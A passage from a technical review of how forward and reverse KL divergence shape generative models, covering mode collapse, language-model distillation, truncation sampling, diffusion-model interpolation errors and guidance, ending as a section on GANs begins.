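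Soletskyi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with normalizing flows, neural networks that turn Gaussian noise into samples through reversible steps and can compute each sample's density. In two dimensions, a flow captured both modes at R = 2.5 and could lose one at R = 3.1. The critical separation fell as the number of dimensions rose. When the flow started from noise that already had two modes, some runs avoided collapse at every separation tried, in up to 128 dimensions. The theory covers only two-component mixtures, but the flows behaved similarly enough to suggest the same cause.

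*Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) offers some indirect support. Replacing a simple model with a normalizing flow helped substantially under forward KL but only marginally under reverse KL. The paper suggests, without testing it, that training may settle on one mode even when the model could represent more. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) describes a common countermeasure called annealing. Training starts on an easier version of the target and gradually moves to the real one, so that the model can find the modes along the way.

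### Too narrow on a single mode

Reverse KL can make a model too narrow even when the target has only one mode. For example, the target might be a Gaussian over two variables with variance 1 each and correlation 0.9. Its probability lies along a thin diagonal ridge. The model is a Gaussian in which the two variables are independent, so it can't tilt to follow the ridge.

Forward KL gives each variable its target variance of 1, so many of the model's samples fall off the ridge. Reverse KL gives each variable a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the target's variance for one variable when the other is known. The model stays on the ridge but covers only the middle of it. Its entropy is 0.83 nats below the target's, while the forward KL solution's is 0.83 nats above.

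*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that for any Gaussian target with correlated variables, the independent model never overstates a variance, understates at least one, and always has too little entropy. Its entropy per variable can be nearly right even when its variances are much too small. For example, if every pair among a large number of variables has a correlation of 0.5, each variance comes out at about half its true value, while the entropy shortfall per variable approaches zero.

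*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that when the target's variables are correlated, a model that treats them as independent cannot match both their individual variances and the generalised variance, a measure of overall spread that determines the entropy of a Gaussian. Such a model therefore has some error whatever the objective, and the direction of KL determines which way it errs.

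The rule is less reliable for non-Gaussian targets. On a set of such targets from Bayesian statistics, Margossian and Saul found that reverse KL understated variances on average, but not for every variable. Zucchet and Linderman show that reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL as the target approaches a flat distribution, and so in theory raises the model's entropy above the target's. They saw no such rise on average in their experiments with large language models.

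## When the direction of the divergence makes a difference

Fitting one Gaussian to two modes is the usual way to explain forward and reverse KL, and papers on language models use it too. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, for example, discuss distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. They illustrate the choice of divergence with a one-peaked student and a two-peaked teacher. To conclude from such a picture that forward KL makes a large model fill gaps and reverse KL makes it drop modes, one has to assume that

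1. the model cannot match the target,
2. training reaches the best model under its objective,
3. the divergence compares whole outputs, such as complete texts, and
4. a neural network errs in the same way as a single Gaussian.

Each of these fails in some realistic cases.

### Giving the model a second component

The target is again an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and +3. A model that is also a mixture of two Gaussians, with adjustable means, variances and weights, can match the target exactly. Both directions of KL are then zero, so they have the same best model. With a single Gaussian, the lowest forward KL was 0.46 nats and the lowest reverse KL was 0.69 nats.

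The second component helps only because the family now contains the target. If we add a third equally heavy mode at +9, the two directions again have different optima. Forward KL is lowest, at about 0.3 nats, with a narrow component on one outer mode and a broad one over the other two. The best version of that arrangement has a reverse KL of 0.48 nats, while leaving out a mode gives only −log(2/3), or 0.41.

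### Close to the target, the directions agree

The direction also matters little when the model is wrong by a small amount. Suppose the two components already sit on the two modes and only their weights are off. Ignoring the slight overlap between the modes, the divergences are:

| Weight on the second mode (correct value 0.5) | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
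| 0.40 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 |
| 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

This agreement extends to a large class of divergences. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_f(p,q) = \sum_x q(x)\,f(u(x)), \qquad u(x) = p(x)/q(x),$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL. When the model is close to the target, we can write p(x)/q(x) = 1 + ε(x) with ε small. The average of ε over the model's samples is zero, because p and q both add up to one. If f has a continuous second derivative, expanding it around 1 therefore leaves

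$$D_f(p,q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f''(1)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\varepsilon(x)^2].$$

Near the target, the choice of f changes a smooth f-divergence to second order only through the constant f''(1), which is 1 for both directions of KL. In *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) rescale every smooth f-divergence to make this constant 1, so they all agree to second order there.

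Forward and reverse KL differ a lot when the model is far from the target. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to the function f that defines an f-divergence doesn't change the divergence, so we can write forward KL with u log u − u + 1 and reverse KL with −log u + u − 1, where u is the target's density divided by the model's. As u approaches zero, the forward KL function approaches 1, while the reverse KL function grows without limit. Forward KL therefore penalizes stray samples mildly, while reverse KL penalizes them severely.

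Zucchet and Linderman apply the local result to training. If a student can reproduce its teacher and starts close to it, the two directions have nearly the same gradients, and training follows nearly the same path with either. They note that the ratio of student to teacher probability must be close to 1 for every token, which a small average KL does not guarantee.

For example, suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million, the student gives it one in a thousand, and the two agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. Forward KL is 0.001 nats and reverse KL is 0.006 nats. Both are small, but the gradient on that token's logit is about seven times larger under reverse KL. If we swap the two probabilities, so that the student underrates the token, the gradient is about 145 times smaller under reverse KL.

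### When training stops short

Soletskyi and colleagues showed that two-component models trained by reverse KL can fail to match a target they are able to represent. The direction can therefore affect the result even when both directions have the same best model. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies the same kind of problem and finds that a suitable annealing schedule reliably prevents mode collapse, even when it would otherwise be unavoidable. The schedule has to balance the starting temperature, which sets how much training flattens the target at first, against the speed of cooling.

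### A toy language model

Unlike a single Gaussian, which has one target to fit, a language model must use the same parameters to fit a different target in every context. Zucchet and Linderman built a small model with this structure.

Each context i has a fixed random vector e_i of 128 numbers. The student multiplies it by a weight matrix W and applies a softmax to get probabilities for 64 tokens. The teacher has its own random distribution in each context, with a chosen perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of entropy and measures the effective number of tokens in the teacher's distribution. By default there are 2,048 contexts, and the teacher's perplexity varies between 1 and 16. Training runs for 40,000 steps and uses every context at each step.

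The number of contexts controls how hard the task is. With up to 128 contexts, the matrix can produce whatever logits are required for every context. With more, improving the fit in one context can worsen it in another. Zucchet and Linderman tried 192 to 67,584 contexts and perplexities from 1 to 32.

With few contexts, the student ended up with almost the same entropy as the teacher under both directions. As the task got harder, forward KL always left the student with more entropy than the teacher, as the entropy identity requires. Reverse KL left it with less, as the one-Gaussian picture suggests, until there were too many contexts or the teacher was too diffuse. The student's entropy then jumped above the teacher's.

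Reverse KL is the cross-entropy H(q,p) minus the entropy H(q), where q is the student and p is the teacher. The cross-entropy constrains the student only if the teacher makes some tokens much less probable than others. If the teacher is nearly uniform over 64 tokens, −log p(x) is about log 64 for each of them, so the cross-entropy is about the same however the student distributes probability among them. The student can then reduce the loss mainly by raising H(q).

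Having too many contexts can flatten the cross-entropy as well, even if the teacher is confident in each one. In the extreme case, a student can't distinguish the contexts and must give the same distribution in all of them. The cross-entropy then depends on each token's average −log p(x) over contexts. The toy teacher gives high probability to different tokens at random, so over many contexts this average is nearly equal for every token. The entropy term then decides the outcome, so the best student is close to uniform. In real text, some words are common in most contexts, so the averages would differ more between tokens.

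For a nearly uniform teacher, Zucchet and Linderman can calculate the result. Every smooth f-divergence reduces to the squared distance between the student's logits and the teacher's, so all of them have the same solution. On average over contexts,

$$H(q) - H(p) \approx \left(1-\frac{h}{n}\right)\bigl(\log d - H(p)\bigr),$$

where h is the length of the context vectors, n the number of contexts (more than h) and d the number of tokens. Since log d is the highest possible entropy, a student with h = 128 and n = 2,048 ends up 15/16 of the way from the teacher's entropy to the maximum. For a teacher with a perplexity of 60, that is a rise of about 0.06 nats. The formula doesn't predict where the jump occurs for less uniform teachers.

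They also trained students with the generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with the mixture m = λp + (1 − λ)q:

$$\mathrm{JS}_\lambda = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|m) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|m).$$

After rescaling, the divergence approaches forward KL as λ goes to 0 and reverse KL as λ goes to 1. Early in training, the student's entropy fell smoothly as λ increased. At convergence, it dropped abruptly over a narrow range of λ, so a small change in λ could greatly change the variety of the student's outputs.

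### Single tokens and whole texts

Suppose a teacher model answers half of all questions in English and half in French. Its distribution over whole texts has two modes, one for each language. But the first few words of an answer settle the language, and after that the distribution over the next token no longer has both modes.

A sequence-level divergence compares the probabilities of whole texts. A token-level divergence compares next-token distributions in each context, then averages over contexts from some chosen source. The chain rule of KL connects the two. For reverse KL it is

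$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\cdot\,|\,y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where y is a text and y_{<t} is the part before position t. The contexts come from the student's own texts, which makes the training on-policy. Swapping p and q gives forward KL, with contexts from the teacher's texts. At the token level there is no such restriction, and one can pair either direction with either source of contexts.

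Whether reverse KL is applied to whole sequences or to individual tokens in contexts from the teacher affects whether the student drops a mode. Suppose the teacher answers in English and French equally often. The student matches the teacher's English perfectly, but its French has a reverse KL of 5 nats per answer, which is only 0.05 nats per token for a 100-token answer. Suppose also that the first token determines the language and that the student can set its probabilities freely. Under the sequence-level objective, the best student answers in French only 0.7% of the time, because each French answer adds 5 nats. Under the token-level objective, the mistakes in French don't affect the best choice of first token, so the student answers in French half the time.

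On-policy training usually resembles the token-level case in this respect, even when its loss equals the sequence-level reverse KL. As Zucchet and Linderman explain, most implementations treat the student's texts as fixed when they compute the gradient. This leaves out each token's effect on later losses, which is noisy and takes a lot of computation to estimate. In the example, the gradient then doesn't lower the probability of choosing French to prevent the mistakes that would follow. Reverse KL can still narrow the choice of each token, but the usual implementation removes one of the pressures on the student to drop whole kinds of answer.

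### The dispute over discrete outputs

*Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither mode-covering nor mode-seeking occurs in the distillation of language models. According to the paper, both depend on continuous distributions and a model with a single peak, while language models choose among discrete tokens and a softmax can have any number of peaks.

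Their proof takes a single context and differentiates each divergence with respect to the student's logit z_j for token j:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}{\partial z_j} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}{\partial z_j} = q_j\left(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\right).$$

The forward KL gradient is zero for every token only if q equals p. The same is true of reverse KL. Every q_j is positive, so the gradient is zero only if the ratio q_j/p_j is the same for all tokens, and that ratio must be 1 because both distributions add up to one. In small simulations, both directions reproduced the teacher's distribution after 200 epochs (passes through the training data), whatever its shape. *SelecTKD* (2025) uses the same argument to explain why different losses gave similar results after long training.

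The proof shows that the two directions share an optimum when the student can adjust every logit independently. Such a student can match any teacher, so the proof excludes misspecification. In a neural network, one parameter affects the logits in many contexts, so training can stop when the gradients from different contexts cancel, even if the individual gradients are not zero. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) raises much the same objection, that the equivalence requires enough capacity and exact optimisation, which are rare when a small student imitates a large teacher over a large vocabulary.

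The tendencies to cover modes and to seek them also appear with discrete outputs. Minka's example with two binary variables shows both, and so does the three-outcome example at the start.

Wu and colleagues do expect a difference early in training, which matters because distillation often stops after 10 or 20 epochs. In their simulations, forward KL first fitted the tokens with high probability under the teacher (the head), while reverse KL first fitted those with low probability (the tail). The formulas above suggest that the part reverse KL fits first depends on the student's initial distribution. Because of the factor q_j, reverse KL acts strongly on unlikely tokens to which the student gives too much probability, and very weakly on tokens to which it gives almost none.

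Wu and colleagues' results with real models are less clear-cut than their simulations. They distilled GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters into a version with 120 million, and LLaMA with 6.7 billion into TinyLLaMA with 1.1 billion, then scored the answers by overlap with reference answers on three test sets. Reverse KL did better in five of the six comparisons, by at most 1.7 points out of 100, a gap they call minor. They also had GPT-4 rate the variety among five answers to the same question from the TinyLLaMA students. The average was 5.23 out of 10 for forward KL and 5.30 for reverse KL. There is no sign here that reverse KL reduced variety, though such ratings are a coarse measure.

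The differences were larger in other experiments. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student with 546 million parameters reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 nats on the data with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. This measure favours forward KL because forward KL trains for something close to it, but the gap does show that the two runs produced different students. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, found that the ranking can change with temperature. Reverse KL scored better at a temperature of 1, while forward KL scored better at higher temperatures, which flatten the distributions during training. A comparison at one temperature is therefore weak evidence about which direction is better in general.

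### Generators that can't jump across a gap

A model can also put probability between modes, or drop a mode, because of how it produces samples. Many image generators pass Gaussian noise through a continuous network. These include variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a classifier. If one noise value leads to one mode and a second leads to another, then as we move gradually from the first value to the second, the output also changes gradually and crosses the gap between the modes. Noise values near that crossing point have positive probability, so some samples must land in the gap.

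Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculate how much probability this takes. Their result depends on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. To reproduce an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means a distance D apart, the network needs

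$$L \ge \sigma\,e^{D^2/(8\sigma^2)}.$$

L must be at least 90 for modes at −3 and +3, and at least 5 × 10²¹ for modes at −10 and +10, which is far more than any ordinary network can achieve.

With a smaller L, the generator has to put some probability in the wrong place. Suppose L is 10 and the generator sends equal numbers of samples to each side of the interval from −1 to 1. Their bound then implies that at least 8% of its samples fall inside the interval, compared with 2.3% for the target, whose modes are centred at −3 and +3. If the generator sends 99% of its samples to one side, the minimum falls to 0.4%. It can therefore place fewer samples in the gap by producing very few from one of the modes, and this trade-off exists whatever divergence it was trained on.

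Salmona and colleagues trained a VAE and a GAN on 50,000 samples from a mixture with modes at −10 and +10, using the same architecture for both generators. The VAE covered both modes but put many samples between them. The GAN put few samples there but missed parts of the target. The GAN's generator had a much larger Lipschitz constant than the VAE's, and each generator put about as little probability between the modes as its constant allowed. Because the two models also had different objectives, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the Lipschitz constant.

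A second experiment varied the constant within the GAN. With the constant limited to at most 1, the GAN produced only one mode. With targets of 5, 15 and 25, it began to produce both modes, but training became more prone to mode collapse.

They also trained a diffusion model, which starts from noise and applies its network many times, adding fresh noise along the way. It separated the two modes without a large Lipschitz constant in the network, probably because repeated steps can together stretch distances far more than one step can. On noisy copies of two images, a 3 and a 7, it again separated the modes but got their proportions wrong.

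A mixture of two Gaussians does not have this limit, because sampling from it starts with a discrete choice of component, so samples can come from either mode without filling the space between them. Language models also sample each token by a discrete choice, so this explanation for probability in the gaps between modes does not apply to them.

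## Blurred and implausible output from likelihood-trained models

Blurry faces and six-fingered hands are different faults, though critics of maximum likelihood often treat them as the same one. A blurry face is an average of several possible faces, whereas a six-fingered hand can be perfectly sharp but lie outside the range of real hands. Forward KL plays some part in both, but blur depends mainly on something else, as an example with a single pixel shows.

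### One pixel, black or white

Suppose a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the model has no information about which. A common kind of model outputs a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ² and learns only its mean m. Its loss on a pixel x is

$$-\log q(x) = \frac{(x-m)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

so maximum likelihood amounts to minimising squared error. If the model always predicts black, its error is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average. If it predicts grey, m = 0.5, its error is always 0.25, and no other prediction does better. Training therefore gives a colour that the pixel never has.

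If the model instead outputs white with probability r and black with probability 1 − r, the average loss, −½ log r − ½ log(1 − r), is lowest at r = ½. Its samples are then black half the time, white half the time and never grey. Both models minimise forward KL and differ only in the form of their output.

For the Gaussian output, the direction of KL matters, as it did for one Gaussian fitted to two modes. If black and white are peaks with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the model has the same standard deviation, reverse KL is 0.69 nats for a model centred on either colour and about 9.1 nats for one centred on grey. Training by reverse KL would give a sharp pixel, but always the same colour. With the two-valued output, training by either direction gives a model that produces each colour half the time.

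A model can allow for both possible values of each pixel and still produce implausible images. If a row of 100 pixels is always either all black or all white, a model that samples each pixel independently produces random speckle. An autoregressive model avoids this by sampling the pixels one at a time and conditioning each on the earlier ones, so the first pixel can be either colour and the rest match it.

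### Variational autoencoders and forecasts

A variational autoencoder has two networks. The encoder turns each training image into a distribution over codes, which are short lists of numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping the codes close to a standard Gaussian, so that the decoder can later turn a code drawn from that Gaussian into a new image.

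In a common version, the decoder outputs the mean of a fixed-variance Gaussian, so squared error again measures reconstruction accuracy. When two images share a code, the decoder's best output for that code is an average of the two. The decoder therefore averages details that the code omits, though it can still render the others sharply.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a proper sample from such a model is the decoder's mean plus Gaussian noise, but many researchers leave out the noise when they display results. The smooth pictures they show are therefore not samples from the distribution that training fitted, which would be grainy as well as blurred.

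Zhang and colleagues also trained a decoder of this kind with forward KL and with reverse KL, adding noise to the data and to the model's output to keep reverse KL finite. On handwritten digits, reverse KL gave sharper samples, as the pixel calculation predicts for a Gaussian output. But the difference may not be due to the direction of KL alone, because the reverse KL model was first trained for 20 epochs with forward KL to prevent mode collapse, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in one run and 0.2 in the other.

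Forecasts of weather or video blur for the same reason if their training minimises squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 5 mm for both, which is not going to happen. In general, the best prediction under squared error is the mean of everything that could follow, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{predictions}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{outcomes}) - \text{average remaining uncertainty}.$$

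The further ahead the forecast looks, the more uncertainty remains and the smoother the prediction becomes.

*Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of this missing variance, applying the identity to diffusion models of images, video and other data. A diffusion model's network receives a noisy image and is trained with squared error to predict the clean one. A perfectly trained network would therefore predict the mean of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Taken one at a time, these predictions vary less than the data do.

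### Sharp images from the same kind of training

A diffusion model's final samples are nevertheless sharp. Each sampling step moves only part of the way towards the current prediction before the network predicts again at a lower noise level. Suppose our black-or-white pixel has a noisy value of 0.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best prediction is 0.525, which is grey. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the best prediction is 0.99995, which is white. Early predictions are blurred because the noise still hides most of the image, and they sharpen as sampling gradually determines the details. With exact predictions and small enough steps, the samples follow the target distribution.

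Autoregressive image models train by exact maximum likelihood, and they too can produce sharp images. The diffusion objective is not generally the same as maximum likelihood, but Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, describe the two as closely related and broadly similar in behaviour. If forward KL caused blur by itself, both kinds of model would be blurry. Blur comes from an output distribution that can't hold several sharp alternatives. Given such an output, forward KL makes the model average the alternatives, where reverse KL would make it pick one. (Generative adversarial networks are also known for sharp images, but researchers disagree about the cause.)

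### The tail of a language model

Text models can produce implausible output but not blurred output, because a sampled token is never halfway between two words. A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so implausible tokens form a long tail. Even if their total probability is small, the chance of drawing at least one grows with the length of the text, as in Aboulalaâ's illustration. If 1% of the tokens a model draws come from this tail, about 99% of its 500-token texts contain at least one.

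Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured the effect with GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters). They had it write 5,000 continuations of web pages, each up to 200 tokens long, using several ways of choosing each token. They computed the perplexity of each set of continuations under the same model, which is higher when the model assigns the text lower probability. They also computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much the continuations overlap, so a lower score means more variety.

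| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Ends in a repeating loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% |

Plain sampling produced text to which the model assigned a much lower probability than it did to human writing. One continuation of a news story about whales described a migration of "umidauda", an animal that doesn't exist. Always taking the most probable token produced text that was too probable and usually got stuck repeating itself.

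Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, cuts off the tail of the distribution after training. At each step it keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to add up to one, and samples from the set. If five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.16, 0.03 and 0.01 and p is 0.95, the first three stay and their new probabilities are 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17. Top-p sampling keeps more tokens when more continuations are plausible. Top-k sampling always keeps the same number, so any k is too small for some contexts and too large for others.

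Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) make the link to forward KL in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. They treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, which maximum likelihood encourages as a hedge against unexpected words. Truncation tries to remove the nearly uniform part. They illustrate the damage this part does with a simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. After they smoothed it with a uniform distribution, a single stray word left it in a context that wasn't in its training data, and the rest of the text was nonsense.

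The mixture is an idealisation, but it shows what truncation can achieve. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that discarding every token below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has nonzero true probability. This guarantee is weak, since even a word that people would use once in a million times has nonzero probability.

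### What truncation removes along with the errors

Top-p also removes good tokens. When a document opens with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p = 0.95 always picks "Trump" next. Hewitt and colleagues proposed cutting a token only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold and one that depends on the entropy of the distribution. This rule allows other names after "Donald", and human raters found the resulting long documents more plausible than those from earlier methods.

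Suppose a model's probabilities match those of human writers exactly. Top-p at 0.95 would then exclude up to 5% of the tokens people choose, and at the full 5% a 500-token human text would contain about 25 tokens that the sampler could never produce. As with any dropped mode, reverse KL is small (at most about 0.05 nats per token), while forward KL is infinite. When Holtzman and colleagues scored variety and quality together, top-k and top-p scored almost zero for the same reason, until they mixed 10% of the original distribution back in. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) argues that common decoding strategies systematically exclude human-like choices of this kind.

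Tests on newer models suggest that the choice of truncation method often matters less than it did for GPT-2. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) examined min-p, which drops every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. In a new human evaluation, min-p was no better than plain sampling or top-p on quality, variety or the trade-off between them. It had an advantage mainly at high temperatures, where every method did worse. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports an evaluation at a temperature of 1 in which top-k, top-p and min-p scored within a point of one another on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

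Raising the temperature can inflate the tail. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and 50,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the tail's share to 63%. Applying top-p after this change would keep most of the tail, but applying it first would remove the tail entirely. The order makes no difference to top-k, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

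### Diffusion samples that fall between modes

Diffusion models can also produce sharp but implausible outputs. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow peaks at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Some of the 100 million samples they drew from the model fell between neighbouring peaks, where there had been no training data. There were fewer of these samples when they used more training data or more sampling steps, or moved a peak further away. In a five-by-five grid of peaks, such samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

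The black-or-white pixel shows why this happens. As the noise shrinks, the best prediction switches from black to white over a narrower range around 0.5. Its slope at the midpoint is 1/(4σ²), which is 25 for a noise level of 0.1 and 2,500 for a level of 0.01. A neural network tends to learn a gentler slope, so a sample near the midpoint may not move all the way to black or white. Aithal and colleagues confirmed this by sampling with the exact score (the gradient of the log density, which determines the best prediction). None of those samples fell between the peaks.

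The training loss does little to correct the slope because it averages over noisy versions of real data, and at a noise level of 0.1 only about 3 in 100,000 noisy pixels have a value between 0.4 and 0.6. For the same reason, forward KL only weakly penalizes a model for placing probability in gaps in the data.

Aithal and colleagues found similar errors in images. They trained a model on simple drawings in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appear at most once, and about 5% of the model's drawings contained the same shape twice. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some with extra or missing fingers, but no blurred hands. The experiment doesn't establish that a six-fingered hand lies between two modes, so applying the number-line result to hands is partly an analogy.

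Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* by changing the smoothness of the learned score. On data with three narrow peaks, stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and a smaller training set each made the score smoother and produced more samples between the peaks. They then added a term to the training loss that favours a sharper score. The share of malformed hand images fell from 23.3% to 5.2% for a model that works directly on pixels, but only from 19.7% to 16.5% for one that works on compressed images. Smoothness is therefore probably a large part of the problem in some models and a small part in others.

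Corrections made during or after sampling have drawbacks. Aithal and colleagues noticed that when a sample is going to be invalid, the predicted final image keeps changing until late in sampling. Discarding the samples whose predictions changed most removed 80% of the malformed hands, but also 19% of the good ones.

In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025), Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues intervened earlier. At every step, a classifier identifies the mode that the unfinished image most resembles, and the sampler steers towards it. This reduced invalid images by more than 70% on two sets of shapes and by 45% on images of hands. Steering towards a target fixed in advance reduced them by 11% on one set of shapes and slightly increased them on the other.

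It is unclear whether dynamic guidance reduces the variety of generated images. Variety is usually measured by recall, the share of real images that resemble generated ones. Triaridis and colleagues report no significant loss of recall on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Bhosale and colleagues interpret the method's recall of 0.23 as mode collapse, since their own method reached 0.51. But they took the 0.23 figure from the earlier paper, which used a different base model, so the gap may not come from the guidance.

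Some interpolation is useful. Triaridis and colleagues give the example of skin tone, where an image between two training examples still shows a realistic hand. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, studies the hypothesis that diffusion models can produce new images because the score is smoothed. The exact score of a finite training set would only lead back to the training images. A correction therefore has to sharpen the score between hands with five fingers and hands with six, without sharpening it everywhere.

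### Guidance as a correction for covering too much

Most image generators already use a correction called guidance. In classifier-free guidance, the network makes one prediction with the prompt, D₁, and one without it, D₀. The sampler then uses

$$D_w = D_0 + w(D_1 - D_0).$$

A guidance scale of w = 1 means no guidance, and larger values push the image away from what the network would generate without a prompt. This makes images follow the prompt more closely, and Karras and colleagues wanted to know why it also makes them look better.

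They argue that the training objective makes a network of limited capacity cover the whole dataset, including rare regions that it hasn't learned to generate well. Predicting without a prompt is harder, so the distribution implied by that prediction is even more spread out. Moving away from the unprompted prediction therefore moves samples inwards, towards the data.

Gaussians show how this could work. Suppose the target has variance 1, the main model 1.5 and the weaker one 3, all with the same mean. The density implied by guidance is proportional to q₁^w q₀^(1−w), where q₁ is the main model's density and q₀ the weaker one's. It has variance 1.5 at w = 1, exactly 1 at w = 2 and 0.6 at w = 4. So a moderate scale corrects the over-dispersion and a large one overshoots. (A real sampler doesn't follow this implied density exactly, as Karras and colleagues note.)

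If this explanation is right, the weaker prediction can also be one that uses the prompt. Karras and colleagues took it from a smaller, less trained version of the same model, a method they call autoguidance. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, they measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images. FID was 2.56 without guidance, 2.23 with classifier-free guidance and 1.34 with autoguidance.

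They also damaged a good model by randomly disabling 5% of its units, which raised FID to 4.98. Guiding this model with a copy that had 10% of its units disabled brought FID back to 2.55. Guidance didn't help when the two copies had different kinds of damage, which supports the idea that the weaker model has to make the same errors on a larger scale.

Backour and colleagues tested that idea on widely used generators by checking whether guidance made predictions of the clean image more accurate, as it should if it corrects the network's errors. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, guidance at the published scale of 4.5 made the predictions less accurate at every sampling step, with up to four times the error. For most of the models they tested, the most accurate scale was 1 or less. These results count against the simplest version of the argument, because in the Gaussian example the scale that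 restores the target's variance would also give the most accurate predictions.

Their own explanation starts from the fact that squared-error predictions vary less than the data. They choose the guidance scale at which guided predictions vary as much as the data, and this rule comes close to the published scales of eleven models. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it gives 7.44, and the published value is 7.5. They also found pairs of models in which guiding either one away from the other improved the images, which is hard to explain if guidance only removes the larger errors of a weaker model. Over-dispersion may still contribute, but it no longer fully explains the scales people use.

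Guidance reduces variety. In a two-dimensional test by Karras and colleagues, classifier-free guidance at w = 4 removed the outliers but also dropped entire branches of the target distribution. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Backour and colleagues found that one standard measure of recall was best without guidance, while the match between image and prompt was best at a scale of 11.5. They suggest that because the same two networks guide all samples, nearby samples are pushed in nearly the same direction and end up in the same mode.

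Repairing a bad fit does not explain all of the narrowing, because guidance can shrink the variance within a class even when the scores are exact, according to a result cited by Luo, Yao and Li (2026) in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*. They also show that strong guidance can make some errors in the learned score distort the samples, although the same errors would have no immediate effect on the distribution without guidance. Raising the guidance scale can therefore reduce variety and damage the images at the same time.

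Autoguidance kept all the branches in the two-dimensional test, and Karras and colleagues present it as a way to improve quality without losing variety. On real images, their evidence is visual comparison and FID, which mixes quality and variety in one score. They leave measuring precision and recall to future work. *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025) measured both when using autoguidance to generate the shapes of small molecules, and found that stronger guidance improved precision but could lower recall.

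## Missing variety in GANs, samplers and distilled image generators

Unlike models trained by maximum likelihood, generative adversarial networks (GANs) are known for producing images that are sharp but often too alike. For example, a GAN trained on handwritten digits may produce only 1s. The original GAN objective corresponds to a divergence other than reverse KL, even though one would expect this pattern from reverse KL.

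### The game between generator and discriminator

A GAN has a generator network, which turns random noise into a sample, and a discriminator network, which estimates the probability D(x) that a sample x came from the data rather than the generator. The discriminator trains as an ordinary classifier on equal numbers of real and generated samples, while the generator learns to make samples that the discriminator rates as real. Goodfellow (2016) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator.

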